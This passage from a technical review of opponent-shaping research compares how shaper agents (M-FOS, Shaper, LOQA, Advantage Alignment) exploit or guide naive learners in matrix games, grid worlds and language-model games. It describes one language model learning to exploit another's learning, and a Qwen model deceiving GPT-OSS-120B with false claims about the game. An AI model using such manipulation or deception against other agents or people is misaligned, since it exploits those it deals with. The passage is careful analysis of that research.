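The first term cancels over a long match, because each episode's Y′ is the next episode's Y. The second term is never negative, and it accumulates over episodes. The shaper can therefore earn up to a/2 per round indefinitely. A learner that takes steps half as large loses half as much.

For example, a learner that leans 0.3 towards heads loses 0.3 per round against a shaper that plays tails. With a step of 0.6, the learner's update moves it to a lean of 0.3 towards tails, but by then the shaper has switched to heads. The learner keeps losing because each update responds to the shaper's policy from the previous episode.

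The table gives the results against naive learners. The step sizes for exact-gradient learners are for the plain discounted sum, as in Lu and colleagues' paper.

| Shaper | Experiment | Naive learner | Shaper earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | Khan and colleagues | PPO | 0.0 |
| LOLA | Lu and colleagues | Exact gradient, step 0.1 | 0.02 |
| M-FOS, genetic algorithm | Lu and colleagues | Exact gradient, step 0.1 | 0.13 |
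| M-FOS, PPO | Lu and colleagues | Exact gradient, step 0.1 | 0.20 |
| MeVa | Cooijmans and colleagues | Exact gradient | 0.24 |
| Shaper | Lee and colleagues | Exact gradient, step 1 | 0.13 |
| DUOS | Lee and colleagues | Exact gradient, step 1 | 0.19 |
| M-FOS, PPO | Lee and colleagues | Exact gradient, step 1 | 0.47 |
| M-FOS | Khan and colleagues | PPO | 0.8 |
| Shaper | Khan and colleagues | PPO | 0.9 |

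LOLA gains almost nothing. In Lu and colleagues' plots, it gradually moves to the equilibrium, where both players choose at random, and stays there. M-FOS instead keeps leading the learner around a cycle, staying one step ahead of it. Cooijmans and colleagues also found that LOLA roughly broke even, at -0.03.

The MeVa paper objects that M-FOS exploits naive learners with "arbitrarily fast policy changes" and so doesn't really learn during a match the way its opponent does. MeVa estimates the long-run return from any pair of policies and changes its own policy gradually, along the gradient of that estimate. It still earned 0.24, slightly more than M-FOS, so this kind of exploitation doesn't require sudden policy changes. LOLA also changes its policy gradually, but it looks only one update ahead.

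### From 0.20 to 0.9

Lu and colleagues reported a score of 0.20 for M-FOS, while Khan and colleagues reported 0.9 for Shaper. The gap has several possible causes, of which the learner's step size is probably the largest. Lu and colleagues used a step of 0.1 in matching pennies, a tenth of the step in their prisoner's dilemma. With that step, *a* is about 0.6 for a learner that is near an even split and ignores the previous round, so the formula gives a profit of about 0.3. Their actual learner has a separate probability for each previous outcome, which makes it harder to steer.

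The PPO learner in Khan and colleagues' matrix games has a learning rate of 1 and takes eight gradient steps after each episode. It may well switch from playing mostly heads to mostly tails in one update, which gives the shaper much more to exploit.

Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they repeated the original M-FOS experiment with a learner step size of 0.1, M-FOS earned 0.194. In their tournament, it earned 0.47 against a learner with ten times that step size, even though it had trained against the slower learner. The tournament also used fewer, shorter matches, so step size may not explain the whole difference.

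A shaper with memory can also exploit a second delay, because the learner updates its policy only after an episode ends. The original M-FOS commits to five probabilities before the episode begins, but Shaper can infer the learner's tendencies from its first few moves and exploit them for the remaining rounds.

Khan and colleagues tested this by resetting Shaper's memory after each episode. With episodes of only two rounds, its score fell from 0.5 to 0.0, because two rounds reveal almost nothing about the learner. With episodes of 100 rounds, it scored 0.5 with or without the reset, so a long episode provides all the information Shaper needs. Their results table labels the reset version as lacking history, but the procedure removes context. It isn't clear why Shaper scored 0.5 in this test and 0.9 in the main experiment.

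The difference in scoring periods also matters, because Lu and colleagues' average includes the first few updates, when M-FOS has only begun to steer the learner.

Training details also account for some of the variation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, M-FOS earned 0.194 only with the shaper's learning rate from the original code. With the rate printed in the original paper, which is ten times lower, it earned 0.134.

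A high score against one learner doesn't carry over to another. The Shaper agent that Lee and colleagues trained earned 0.72 as one player and 0.76 as the other in their reproduction check, but only 0.13 against the exact-gradient learner in the tournament. It had trained with a PPO learner, and a cycle has to fit the speed and direction of the particular learner's updates.

Chang and Kaelbling's much earlier result shows how much the learning rule matters. Their opponent was a "policy hill climber", which shifts its policy at a constant speed towards whichever action currently looks better, however small the advantage. In their idealised cycle, the exploiting agent wins when the coins differ, and the opponent takes one unit of time to move from always heads to always tails. The exploiter plays tails while the opponent moves from always heads to an even mix, and gains 1/4. It then moves gradually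 to an even mix itself while the opponent continues towards always tails, and loses only 1/12. Finally, it switches to heads, and the cycle repeats in the other direction.

The net gain is 1/6 per round, even when the opponent takes very small steps. A gradient learner would be harder to lead this way because it slows down as its incentive shrinks. In practice, Chang and Kaelbling's agent had to estimate its opponent's policy and speed from the last 5,000 rounds, and it earned about 0.08 per round.

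Learners can also get better at resisting such cycles. Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained new agents to exploit DUOS in matching pennies and then trained DUOS against them. This cut the profit of a newly trained exploiter from 0.376 to 0.144 per round. DUOS lost on average to both M-FOS and Shaper before this training and narrowly beat both afterwards.

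## The Coin Game and other grid worlds

In a matrix game, a learner can choose either action in every round, and five probabilities describe its whole policy. In a grid world, the learner uses a neural network to pick a direction to move based on the board, and cooperating takes many moves instead of one.

A shaper in a grid world can change which choices a learner gets to try, as well as what each choice is worth. The learner learns only from the coins it reaches, and a faster player can take those coins first. If the learner scores badly, the shaper may have steered it into giving way, or the learner may never have learned to play.

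The security level is less useful here too. In the Coin Game, a player has no sure way to stop the other from taking its coins, so a learner with a very low score may have had no safe alternative. Comparing its score with the baseline outcome makes more sense.

### M-FOS against a beginner

Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS in the Coin Game on a three-by-three grid. Its partner was a naive learner that trained with PPO.

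| Pairing | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and a naive learner | 44.26 | -24.62 |
| Two naive learners | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Two M-FOS agents | 20.56 | 20.56 |

These appear to be totals over a whole meta-episode of 256 steps. Lee and colleagues count 240 steps that give a reward, which would fit if one step in each episode gives none. Dividing by 240 gives about 0.18 points per step for M-FOS and about -0.10 for the learner, compared with 0.02 for each of two naive learners.

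The learner loses points only when M-FOS takes a coin of the learner's colour. It loses 2 points each time, so M-FOS must have taken more than 12 of these coins on average. Even so, M-FOS and the learner had a joint score of 19.64, compared with 8.50 for two naive learners. The joint score rises only when a player collects a coin of its own colour.

The learner's own behaviour probably accounts for part of that difference. Lu and colleagues plotted how often the learner picked up coins of its own colour, and this rate rose over the inner episodes when its partner was M-FOS. The learner became more cooperative, which is evidence of shaping.

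The size of M-FOS's score is less certain. When Lee and colleagues reran M-FOS in this game, it scored 113.55, 105.21 and 75.94, all well above 44.26. There is also no LOLA score for comparison. Lu and colleagues left out LOLA and Meta-MAPG because earlier work had found that neither achieved much even in a simplified, fully cooperative version of the game.

### A hundred new learners

In a larger study, Khan and colleagues trained each shaper until its score stopped improving, then tested it against new naive learners over 100 random seeds. The table gives points per episode. The last two rows are baselines, and the frozen naive agent comes from a fully trained pair of naive learners.

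| The learner's partner | Partner's mean | Learner's mean | Partner's median | Learner's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 4.63 | -3.35 | 3.46 | -1.73 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | -4.17 | 4.48 | -2.63 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolution | 3.13 | 2.27 | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 0.94 | -0.23 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Frozen naive agent | 0.70 | -0.30 | 0.07 | 1.48 |
| Another new naive learner | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

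Shaper and Good Shepherd both leave the learner far below the baseline, while M-FOS trained by evolution leaves the learner about 2 points above it. Measured by the median, that learner earns slightly more than M-FOS does.

The episodes in this study also seem to last 16 steps. If so, Lu and colleagues' M-FOS earned 2.77 per episode and the learner it played against earned -1.54, a much more lopsided result than either M-FOS result in the table. Across these three results, in roughly the same game, the learner lost heavily, lost slightly and gained a lot. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the optimiser seems to matter as much as the method.

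The averages need some caution because the reported spread is inconsistent with them. Khan and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.67 for the learner facing Shaper, but the mean and median in the table differ by 1.62, and the mean and median of the same numbers can never differ by more than one standard deviation. The 0.67 may be a standard error, in which case the standard deviation over 100 seeds would be about ten times as large and individual learners' results would have varied widely. The median learner still lost, but its loss was only about half the mean loss.

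Khan and colleagues also looked at how often Shaper picks up coins of its own colour. Before either player has taken a coin, it does so only about 15% of the time, compared with 25% if the learner has already taken a coin of the learner's colour. The rate is also about 25% once Shaper has been taking the learner's coins while the learner takes its own. Khan and colleagues think Shaper cooperates occasionally in this last situation because a learner that never got anything back would probably learn to defect.

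The two situations differ in what the learner has done in the current episode, so a memory that resets after each episode would be enough to explain the difference between 15% and 25%. The difference therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that Shaper uses its memory of earlier episodes to judge how exploitable the learner is.

### Blocked or shaped?

Khan and colleagues raise two objections to the Coin Game as a test of shaping, and the more serious one is that a shaper can win without shaping anyone. Late in training, a shaper has learned to reach coins quickly, while each new learner starts out moving at random. Khan and colleagues found that skilled agents could take so many coins that the new learner had too few rewards to learn from.

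A blocked learner can produce similar scores to an exploited one. Suppose a learner never reaches a coin while a skilled player collects both colours equally. The skilled player gains 1 point per coin, and the learner loses 2 points for each coin of its own colour, which is half of them. Their scores are therefore equal and opposite, such as 5 and -5. Good Shepherd's scores of 5.44 and -4.17 are fairly close to this.

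To check for blocking, Khan and colleagues recommend training a new learner against an already competent agent and counting the coins the learner collects. They consider the learner competent if it collects about as many as a learner trained against a stationary partner. Learners struggled to pass this test in the original game. When their view of the board was changed so that it was always centred on them, they collected roughly as many coins as their skilled opponents, which included a trained PPO agent and two greedy players.

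The centred view probably works because the edges of the grid wrap around, so only relative positions matter. On a three-by-three grid, it turns nine equivalent positions into one, so the learner has only a ninth as many situations to learn.

The learner that faced the frozen naive agent in the table averaged -0.30, compared with -3.35 against Shaper, even though the frozen agent already knew how to reach coins. A partner's skill alone therefore doesn't explain the losses against Shaper. It could still explain some of them, because the naive agent learned against an equally skilled partner, while Shaper trained against thousands of beginners and probably became better at beating them to the coins.

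Shaper's colour preferences give better evidence. If the learner had collected nothing, Shaper would have had to take its own colour about 64% of the time to produce scores of 4.63 and -3.35. Khan and colleagues report rates of 25% or lower. If Shaper's rate stayed at or below 25% throughout the episode, the learner must have collected at least 3.6 coins of its own colour per episode to score -3.35. This rough calculation suggests that the learner had learned to play and mostly left Shaper's coins alone.

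The same calculation isn't possible for Good Shepherd or Lu and colleagues' M-FOS because their colour preferences aren't available in the same detail. Lu and colleagues' learner also had only 16 updates to learn both how to reach coins and which ones to leave. Its total of -24.62 includes the episodes in which it could barely play, so blocking may account for much of it.

### What the board reveals

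The other objection is that the Coin Game doesn't test memory. Good Shepherd earned more than Shaper, even though it has no memory and so shouldn't be able to punish a learner for a coin taken several moves ago.

Khan and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the current board often shows what has just happened. If both players and a coin are on the same square, the players almost certainly went for the same coin, and a new one then appeared there. Since each coin belongs to only one player, the other player must have defected. The only other way to reach this position is for everything to start on the same square, which they calculate has a 0.12% chance of happening. An agent that reacts to the board alone can therefore reward and punish recent moves without remembering them.

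This objection limits what the Coin Game can show about methods, but it doesn't cast doubt on the learner's losses. A fixed policy can extract a lot in the prisoner's dilemma if it responds to the learner's last move, and the Coin Game board gives Good Shepherd some information about that move. The result mainly weakens arguments that use a high Coin Game score as evidence that a shaper plans over long stretches of play or needs a memory of earlier episodes.

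### A game in which the shaper needs a partner

Khan and colleagues therefore moved to "IPD in the Matrix", a game adapted from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Two agents move around an eight-by-eight grid, each seeing only the part in front of it, and pick up Cooperate and Defect coins. An agent is ready to interact once it holds at least one coin, and either agent can trigger an interaction by firing a beam at the other. Both then receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with each agent's mix of coins determining its strategy. For example, an agent with one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates with probability 25%. The agents then freeze for five steps before restarting in new positions, and the coins return.

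| The learner's partner | Partner earns per episode | Learner earns per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolution | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 7.42 | 7.28 |
| Frozen naive agent | 6.33 | 6.96 |
| Another new naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Here the learner benefits from playing with every shaper. It earns about four times the baseline with Shaper, and even more with Good Shepherd or M-FOS trained by evolution. Those last two shapers earn less than the learner does.

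Let p be the shaper's share of Cooperate coins in an interaction and q the learner's share. On average, the shaper's payoff exceeds the learner's by (T - S)(q - p), where T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector, so the agent with the smaller share of Cooperate coins earns more. M-FOS earned less than its learner, so it must have cooperated more.

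M-FOS trained to maximise its own return, so a generous objective doesn't explain this, and its return of 15.49 is still almost three times what a naive agent gets. Training probably converged on an arrangement that favoured the learner because it failed to find one better for M-FOS, perhaps because of M-FOS's two-part design. A weaker shaper also benefited the learner in the Coin Game.

Shaper steers its learner by controlling which coins are left. In the first 20 or so episodes, it picks up almost every coin on the grid, about 3.5 at a time, and especially the Defect coins. The learner finds mostly Cooperate coins, takes those into the interaction and receives some reward. Its update then makes it more likely to collect Cooperate coins in future, since it has had little chance to discover that Defect coins would earn it more reward.

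Shaper ends up with a Cooperate share of about 0.4 and the learner with about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for two naive learners. By the formula above, these shares should put Shaper further ahead than 22.44 to 21.49, so the shares are probably approximate.

Extortion makes cooperation worthwhile by rewarding it, whereas removing the Defect coins takes away the alternative while the learner is still forming its habits. A skilled player in the Coin Game can use the same ability to keep coins from a beginner, but here it helps the learner, because Shaper earns nothing unless both agents hold coins and interact. Khan and colleagues note that this rule gives a shaper an incentive to speed up the other agent's learning. In the Coin Game, by contrast, a shaper can collect points on its own, and an unskilled partner leaves more coins for it.

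The gains last when learning continues. After 1,000 episodes, the learner facing Shaper earned 22.40 and Shaper earned 21.94. The medians are again less consistent than the means. M-FOS has a median of only 10.47. Good Shepherd's learner has a median of 6.84 but a mean of 24.35, a gap so large that one figure may be a misprint.

Khan and colleagues also had the trained shapers play each other without further updates. Two Shaper agents earned 16.48 each, and two M-FOS agents earned 16.25 each. When Shaper played Good Shepherd, Shaper earned 28.61 and Good Shepherd earned 20.23. When Shaper played M-FOS, they earned only 7.32 and 5.08, respectively. Two Good Shepherd agents earned exactly 0, so they may never have interacted. Evidently, a policy that works well against naive learners can depend on how those learners respond to it.

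### The zero-sum version

"IMP in the Matrix" uses the same grid and rules with the payoffs of matching pennies. Shaper earned 0.14 per episode and the learner it played against earned -0.14. M-FOS earned 0.11 when trained by evolution and 0.04 when trained with PPO, and Good Shepherd earned 0.00. An agent can guarantee itself 0 by never picking up a coin, because the other agent then can't force an interaction. Shaper's learner therefore fell slightly below its security level.

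The gain is also small compared with the noise. When two naive learners trained together, one earned 0.10 and the other -0.10, although neither was shaping the other. In the matrix version, Shaper earned 0.9 in every round, so moving the game to a grid removes nearly all of its gain.

A slower learner is a likely reason, since the profit in matching pennies shrinks as the learner's steps get smaller. In the grid worlds, the learner is a recurrent network with a learning rate of 0.005, compared with 1 in the matrix games. The two rates apply to different kinds of parameters, so they aren't directly comparable, but the network probably changes its behaviour much less per update. Shaper also sees the learner's coins only during an interaction, which makes it harder to predict what the learner will bring next.

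### CleanUp-lite: getting the learner to do the work

Meulemans and colleagues tested shaping in CleanUp-lite, a game about shared work. Two agents share a small grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. An agent earns 1 point for picking an apple and nothing for cleaning the river. When the river is clean, a new apple appears at every step. Each patch of dirt lowers the probability of a new apple by 1/3, so no apples appear when there are three patches. The game begins with three patches, and a new patch appears with probability 0.35 per step.

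One of the agents has to clean, and each would prefer the other to do it. An agent can also "zap" the other from up to two cells away. A zap works 90% of the time and freezes its target for five steps, during which the target can neither clean nor harvest.

Meulemans and colleagues trained a shaper against naive learners with COALA-PG, their policy-gradient method. The learners didn't start from scratch, because they would have learned too slowly. Over a meta-episode, the shaper led them to zap less and to clean significantly more than it did. The river stayed cleaner, more apples grew, and the shaper earned more than agents trained with M-FOS's update rule or with a simpler policy gradient.

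The learners also earned more on average than learners whose partners had trained with the other methods, even though they did most of the cleaning. As in "IPD in the Matrix", the shaper needs a productive partner, since a frozen or idle learner cleans nothing. But the partners trained with other methods may have been poor ones, so the result doesn't show that a learner does better with this shaper than with another naive learner.

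### LOQA, Advantage Alignment and later tests

Newer shapers handle larger games at lower cost, but their Coin Game tests mostly leave naive learners out. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, replaced the simulated learning step with a simpler model of the other player. The model assumes that the other player chooses action b in situation s with probability

π(b | s) = exp Q(s, b) / Σ exp Q(s, b′)

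where Q is the total reward the other player can expect after an action, and the sum runs over all its possible actions b′. LOQA's own policy affects Q. If LOQA defects more often after the other player defects, the value of defecting falls, and the model predicts less of it. LOQA estimates this effect from sampled play and adjusts its policy to make the other player's helpful actions more valuable.

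Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA against current and earlier copies of itself, then entered ten trained agents in a Coin Game league. Two LOQA agents earned about 0.3 points per step each, close to the 0.35 that two constant cooperators earn. Against a constant defector, LOQA lost only 0.05 per step. On the same scale, Lu and colleagues' two M-FOS agents earned about 0.09 each, which suggests they were far from full cooperation, although the two versions' rules may differ.

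LOQA also does better on larger boards, where an agent needs several moves to retaliate. All its runs met Aghajohari and colleagues' strictest standard for reciprocal cooperation on grids up to six by six, while no M-FOS or POLA run met it on grids larger than three by three.

The league contained other fully trained agents and players with fixed rules, but no naive learner that kept updating. The results therefore show that LOQA cooperates with other LOQA agents and resists a defector, but not how it would divide the gains with a learner. LOQA assumes that opponents choose actions based on the value of those actions, and Aghajohari and colleagues say that it can't shape opponents that don't. A PPO learner fits this assumption only loosely.

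Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the same idea to a change in the ordinary policy gradient. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. In place of its own advantage A¹ at step t, the agent uses

A¹ₜ + βγ · (sum of its own discounted past advantages) · A²ₜ

where A² is the other player's advantage and β sets the strength of the shaping. If play has gone well for the agent so far, the extra term favours actions that help the other player. If it has gone badly, the term favours actions that hurt the other player. The result resembles tit-for-tat, and Duque and colleagues proved that the updates of LOLA and LOQA contain terms of a similar form.

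The Coin Game tests in the Advantage Alignment paper follow LOQA's format. Advantage Alignment agents cooperate with each other and with a constant cooperator, and a constant defector can't exploit them. The tests again don't include a match against a naive learner. The paper describes the penalty for losing a coin as 3 instead of the usual 2, so its scores may not be comparable with those of other papers.

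*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) later applied Advantage Alignment outside the Coin Game, in a simulation where companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk and investors choose among them. The Advantage Alignment agents trained in self-play and ended with more total wealth than separate groups of PPO agents, but the two kinds of agent never interacted.

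The same work gives a reason to expect Advantage Alignment to be fairly gentle. Early in training, an agent's estimates of future reward lag behind its improving policy, so its past advantages tend to be positive. The extra term then favours actions that help other agents, regardless of what those agents have done. This bias towards cooperation fades as the estimates catch up. M-FOS and Shaper have no such bias. Neither the Coin Game league nor the investment simulation tested whether it would protect a naive learner.

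In one test, Lee and colleagues paired naive learners with Reciprocator, a method that gives an agent extra rewards tied to the other player's returns. The naive learners took coins of their own colour 61.7% of the time, compared with 47.3% and 53.1% in two control conditions. The shift towards cooperation is modest, and the colour rate doesn't show whether the learners came out ahead, because that also depends on how many coins of their colour Reciprocator took.

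## Language models as shapers and as learners

Unlike the learners in the matrix games and grid worlds, which started with random policies, a language model starts with habits from its training text. It also has far too many weights for methods like LOLA that need second derivatives. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (released in October 2025, published at ICLR 2026), Segura, Hailes and Musolesi tested whether one language model can still shape another. Their method, ShapeLLM, follows the approach of M-FOS and Shaper, and its scores are among the most lopsided that any shaper has achieved.

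### Two copies of one small model

Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. PPO trains a small set of added weights in each copy and leaves the original weights unchanged. In every round, a player reads a prompt that lists the payoffs and replies with a single token, such as C or D. If it replies with any other token, it receives a penalty one point below the lowest payoff in the game.

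The learner sees only the previous pair of moves and updates after each inner episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updates after five episodes, and its objective is its total return over all five. Its prompt also includes running counts of the four possible outcomes since the meta-episode began. These counts, which replace Shaper's recurrent memory, leave out the order of events but are enough to work out how far the meta-episode has run and how often the learner has cooperated.

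The table gives the payoffs in the five games, with the shaper's first.

| Game (first action / second action) | Both play the first | Shaper first, learner second | Shaper second, learner first | Both play the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies (heads / tails) | 1, -1 | -1, 1 | -1, 1 | 1, -1 |
| Chicken (swerve / straight) | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | -5, -5 |
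| Stag hunt (stag / hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a changed reward for the shaper | 6, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

M-FOS and Shaper face a new learner in each meta-episode, but ShapeLLM's learner almost certainly keeps its weights from one meta-episode to the next. The learner makes only five small updates per meta-episode, yet learners that began by cooperating about a quarter of the time ended up cooperating in nearly every round. Over the 200 to 300 meta-episodes of training, a learner that never resets makes 1,000 to 1,500 updates, which could much more plausibly produce such a large change.

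If so, ShapeLLM is a narrower test of shaping than its predecessors. The shaper trains with the same partner throughout. Its own weights also keep changing, so some of its influence may come from those gradual changes rather than from a strategy it could repeat. Pairing a frozen, fully trained shaper with a new learner would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Exploitation in three games

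The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | -0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | -0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The shaper's 3.96 in the prisoner's dilemma is above the ceiling of 3.67, which confirms that the learner fell below its security level.

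Segura and colleagues describe three phases in the shaper's training. In the first, the shaper starts out cooperating often, then cuts back sharply. In the second, its cooperation levels off at a rate that keeps the learner cooperating. In the third, its cooperation declines slowly until it defects almost all the time. During the second phase, the shaper may still be rewarding the learner enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but by the end it defects too often to do so.

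In chicken, the shaper sharply reduces its swerving early in training, and the learner gives way. When two naive learners play each other, their payoffs also end up unequal in every run, but the shaper always gets the higher payoff against a learner.

The matching pennies score is harder to explain. The learner won only about one round in 200, even though Segura and colleagues had cut its learning rate to a tenth of the usual value, which should have given the shaper less to exploit. At the usual rate, two naive learners had settled on fixed choices instead of mixing. The shaper won equally often on heads and on tails, which suggests that the learner followed a predictable pattern. It may have been stuck in that pattern, because each update used only 100 rounds and many updates would have contained no win to learn from. Its best reply would earn at least 0, so a score of -0.99 can't last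 if the learner ever leaves the pattern.

### Learners with different habits

A language model's first moves depend heavily on what the actions are called. Segura and colleagues used this to create learners with different starting policies. They tried all 325 pairs of capital letters as action labels and picked pairs for which the untrained model chose the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. They then trained a new shaper against each learner.

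Every shaper exploited its learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99, while learners earned between 0.01 and 0.07. Shapers reduced their cooperation faster against learners that began more cooperative. Shapers earned between 0.96 and 0.99 in matching pennies and between 2.95 and 3.00 in chicken.

The prisoner's dilemma test was easier than those percentages make it look, because the untrained model tends to keep cooperating after its partner defects. The table gives its starting probabilities of cooperating, assuming that the published figures list the learner's own move first. The last column, calculated from these probabilities, shows how often each untrained learner would cooperate with a partner that always defects.

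| Target | After both cooperated | After it cooperated and its partner defected | After it defected and its partner cooperated | After both defected | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 86% |
| 25% | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 49% |

Even the least cooperative learner would have cooperated with a constant defector about half the time. The shaper still had to prevent training from removing this habit, since two naive learners that used the labels C and D ended in mutual defection. But a model that punished defection from the start would be a harder target.

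Changing the prompt made more difference. When a table replaced the written list of payoffs, the shaper earned 3.50 and the learner 0.53, which implies that the learner cooperated in about 88% of rounds and the shaper in about 14%. When the prompt listed the actions in reverse order, both models began by choosing the first action almost every time, and in some runs this never changed. After Segura and colleagues added an exploration bonus, the shaper earned 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2.77 in chicken, though in one chicken run the shaper still never tried going straight.

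Segura and colleagues also adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and learners, because results under the default settings varied widely between runs. Some shapers had learned to give illegal answers, apparently because this made their future returns easier to predict. They warn that agents could be vulnerable to opponents that have no knowledge of or control over them. ShapeLLM works without access to the learner's weights, but an attacker would still need enough practice with the target to find settings that work.

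### Is extra information enough?

The shaper sees more of the past than the learner, which might give it an advantage without any shaping. To check, Segura and colleagues trained two naive learners together and showed one of them the outcome counts for the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still earned 1.00, and in matching pennies both stayed near 0. But in chicken, the better-informed learner earned 2.60 and its partner 1.38, because the former got the better outcome in four of five runs.

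The starting policies caused this result. When training began, the informed learner was already going straight, while its partner swerved in 40% of rounds. Segura and colleagues reversed this initial bias by giving the partner different action labels. The informed learner then earned 1.00 in every run, and its partner earned 3.00. A ShapeLLM shaper facing a learner with the same labels earned 2.99. This is strong evidence for shaping, because the shaper won from a starting position in which the informed learner always lost.

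The control doesn't match the shaper in every other respect, because the informed learner's counts reset after each episode, while the shaper's last for five episodes. A summary of the conference version of *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes a further test in the prisoner's dilemma, in which shaping failed when the shaper lost its record of earlier episodes. That record therefore seems necessary, but neither test shows what a naive learner would achieve with the same record but without the shaper's longer objective.

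### Games in which the learner gains

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. If the other player hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3p + (1 - p). Hunting stag is therefore better when p is above one half. Two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, because nine runs in ten ended with both hunting hare. When one player was a shaper, both earned 3.96.

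The shaper was still maximising only its own payoff. It helped the learner because the same outcome is best for both, and it only had to hunt stag often enough for the learner to follow. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma result, this one should last if the learner keeps learning, since switching to hare would lower its payoff from 4 to 3.

To get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then earned 5.88 and the learner 2.86, while two naive learners earned 1 each. These scores imply that both players cooperated in about 95% of rounds. Under the original payoffs, the same play would have earned the shaper about 3.

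The new reward changes the shaper's goal but not how it can influence the learner. The learner can still earn 4 by defecting against a partner that always cooperates, so the shaper has to make its own cooperation depend on the learner's. The experiment shows that ShapeLLM can teach a learner to cooperate when cooperation is the shaper's goal. It is not evidence that the shaper would bring about mutual cooperation under the ordinary payoffs, where it took almost all of the reward.

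Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but found that this moves the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. In any round, cooperating raises the sum by 2 whatever the learner does, so punishing a defector always lowers the shaper's immediate reward. A shaper that looks far enough ahead might still punish, as M-FOS seems to have done when it maximised the players' average reward and reached mutual cooperation.

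### Larger models and free conversation

ShapeLLM's main results come from one small model that can answer with only one of two words. The confidence intervals are narrow, often within 0.01 or 0.02, but they come from five runs that all start from the same pretrained weights, so they don't show how much the results would differ with other models. The summary of the conference version mentions a successful test with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an even smaller model. Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be better at shaping or harder to shape, and whether conversation would strengthen or weaken shaping.

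Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, went further on both counts. They trained models with four to eight billion parameters, and one of their games, Trust-and-Split, includes free messages. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both simultaneously state how many coins they want. If both always demand everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points per round. If they are honest and leave the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50.

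When Piche and colleagues trained models with ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play, the models learned to play greedily in every game. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully and then demanded all the coins.

The same training taught a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to exploit a much larger one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which ran with low reasoning effort. The Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, produced a similar result.

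In these runs, the naive learner is the exploiter rather than the victim. Its victim has frozen weights and can't learn from its losses, so this isn't opponent shaping, which works by influencing how an opponent learns.

In another experiment, which is closer to shaping, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen models with Advantage Alignment, in self-play against current and earlier versions of themselves. They then froze these agents and trained a new naive learner against each one, a kind of match missing from Advantage Alignment's Coin Game tests. The learners ended up cooperating, because the frozen agents punished greedy demands and returned to cooperation when their partners did. The shaping benefits both players in this case.

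Advantage Alignment agents exploit partners that never punish them. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 points per round against agents trained to maximise the players' joint reward, which earned 37.1. Training is also unreliable. Two of the eight runs in that game ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output.

Two studies from 2026 deal with related skills. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* introduces a training method that accounts for a model's influence on its counterpart. The method improved strategic reasoning in models of several sizes, but the training used self-play, so the result gives little indication of how a naive learner would fare. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a trained 30-billion-parameter model outperformed much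 larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, capturing more than twice as much of the available surplus. That result measures bargaining skill and doesn't show whether the model can influence what a counterpart learns.

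## Which learning rules can be exploited, and by how much

Each experiment so far pitted a shaper against one particular learner. A branch of game theory studies the more general question of how much a player can earn against an opponent whose learning rule it knows. Papers in this field call the shaper an "optimizer". Most study a one-shot game, such as a single round of matching pennies, which the same two players repeat many times. They judge a learning rule by its regret.

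### Two kinds of regret

A learner's external regret is the extra payoff it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, if the other player's moves had stayed the same. Suppose a learner playing matching pennies gains 1 when the coins match and loses 1 when they differ, and it wins five rounds out of ten, for a total of 0. If the other player showed heads seven times, always playing heads would have earned 7 - 3 = 4, so the learner's external regret is 4.

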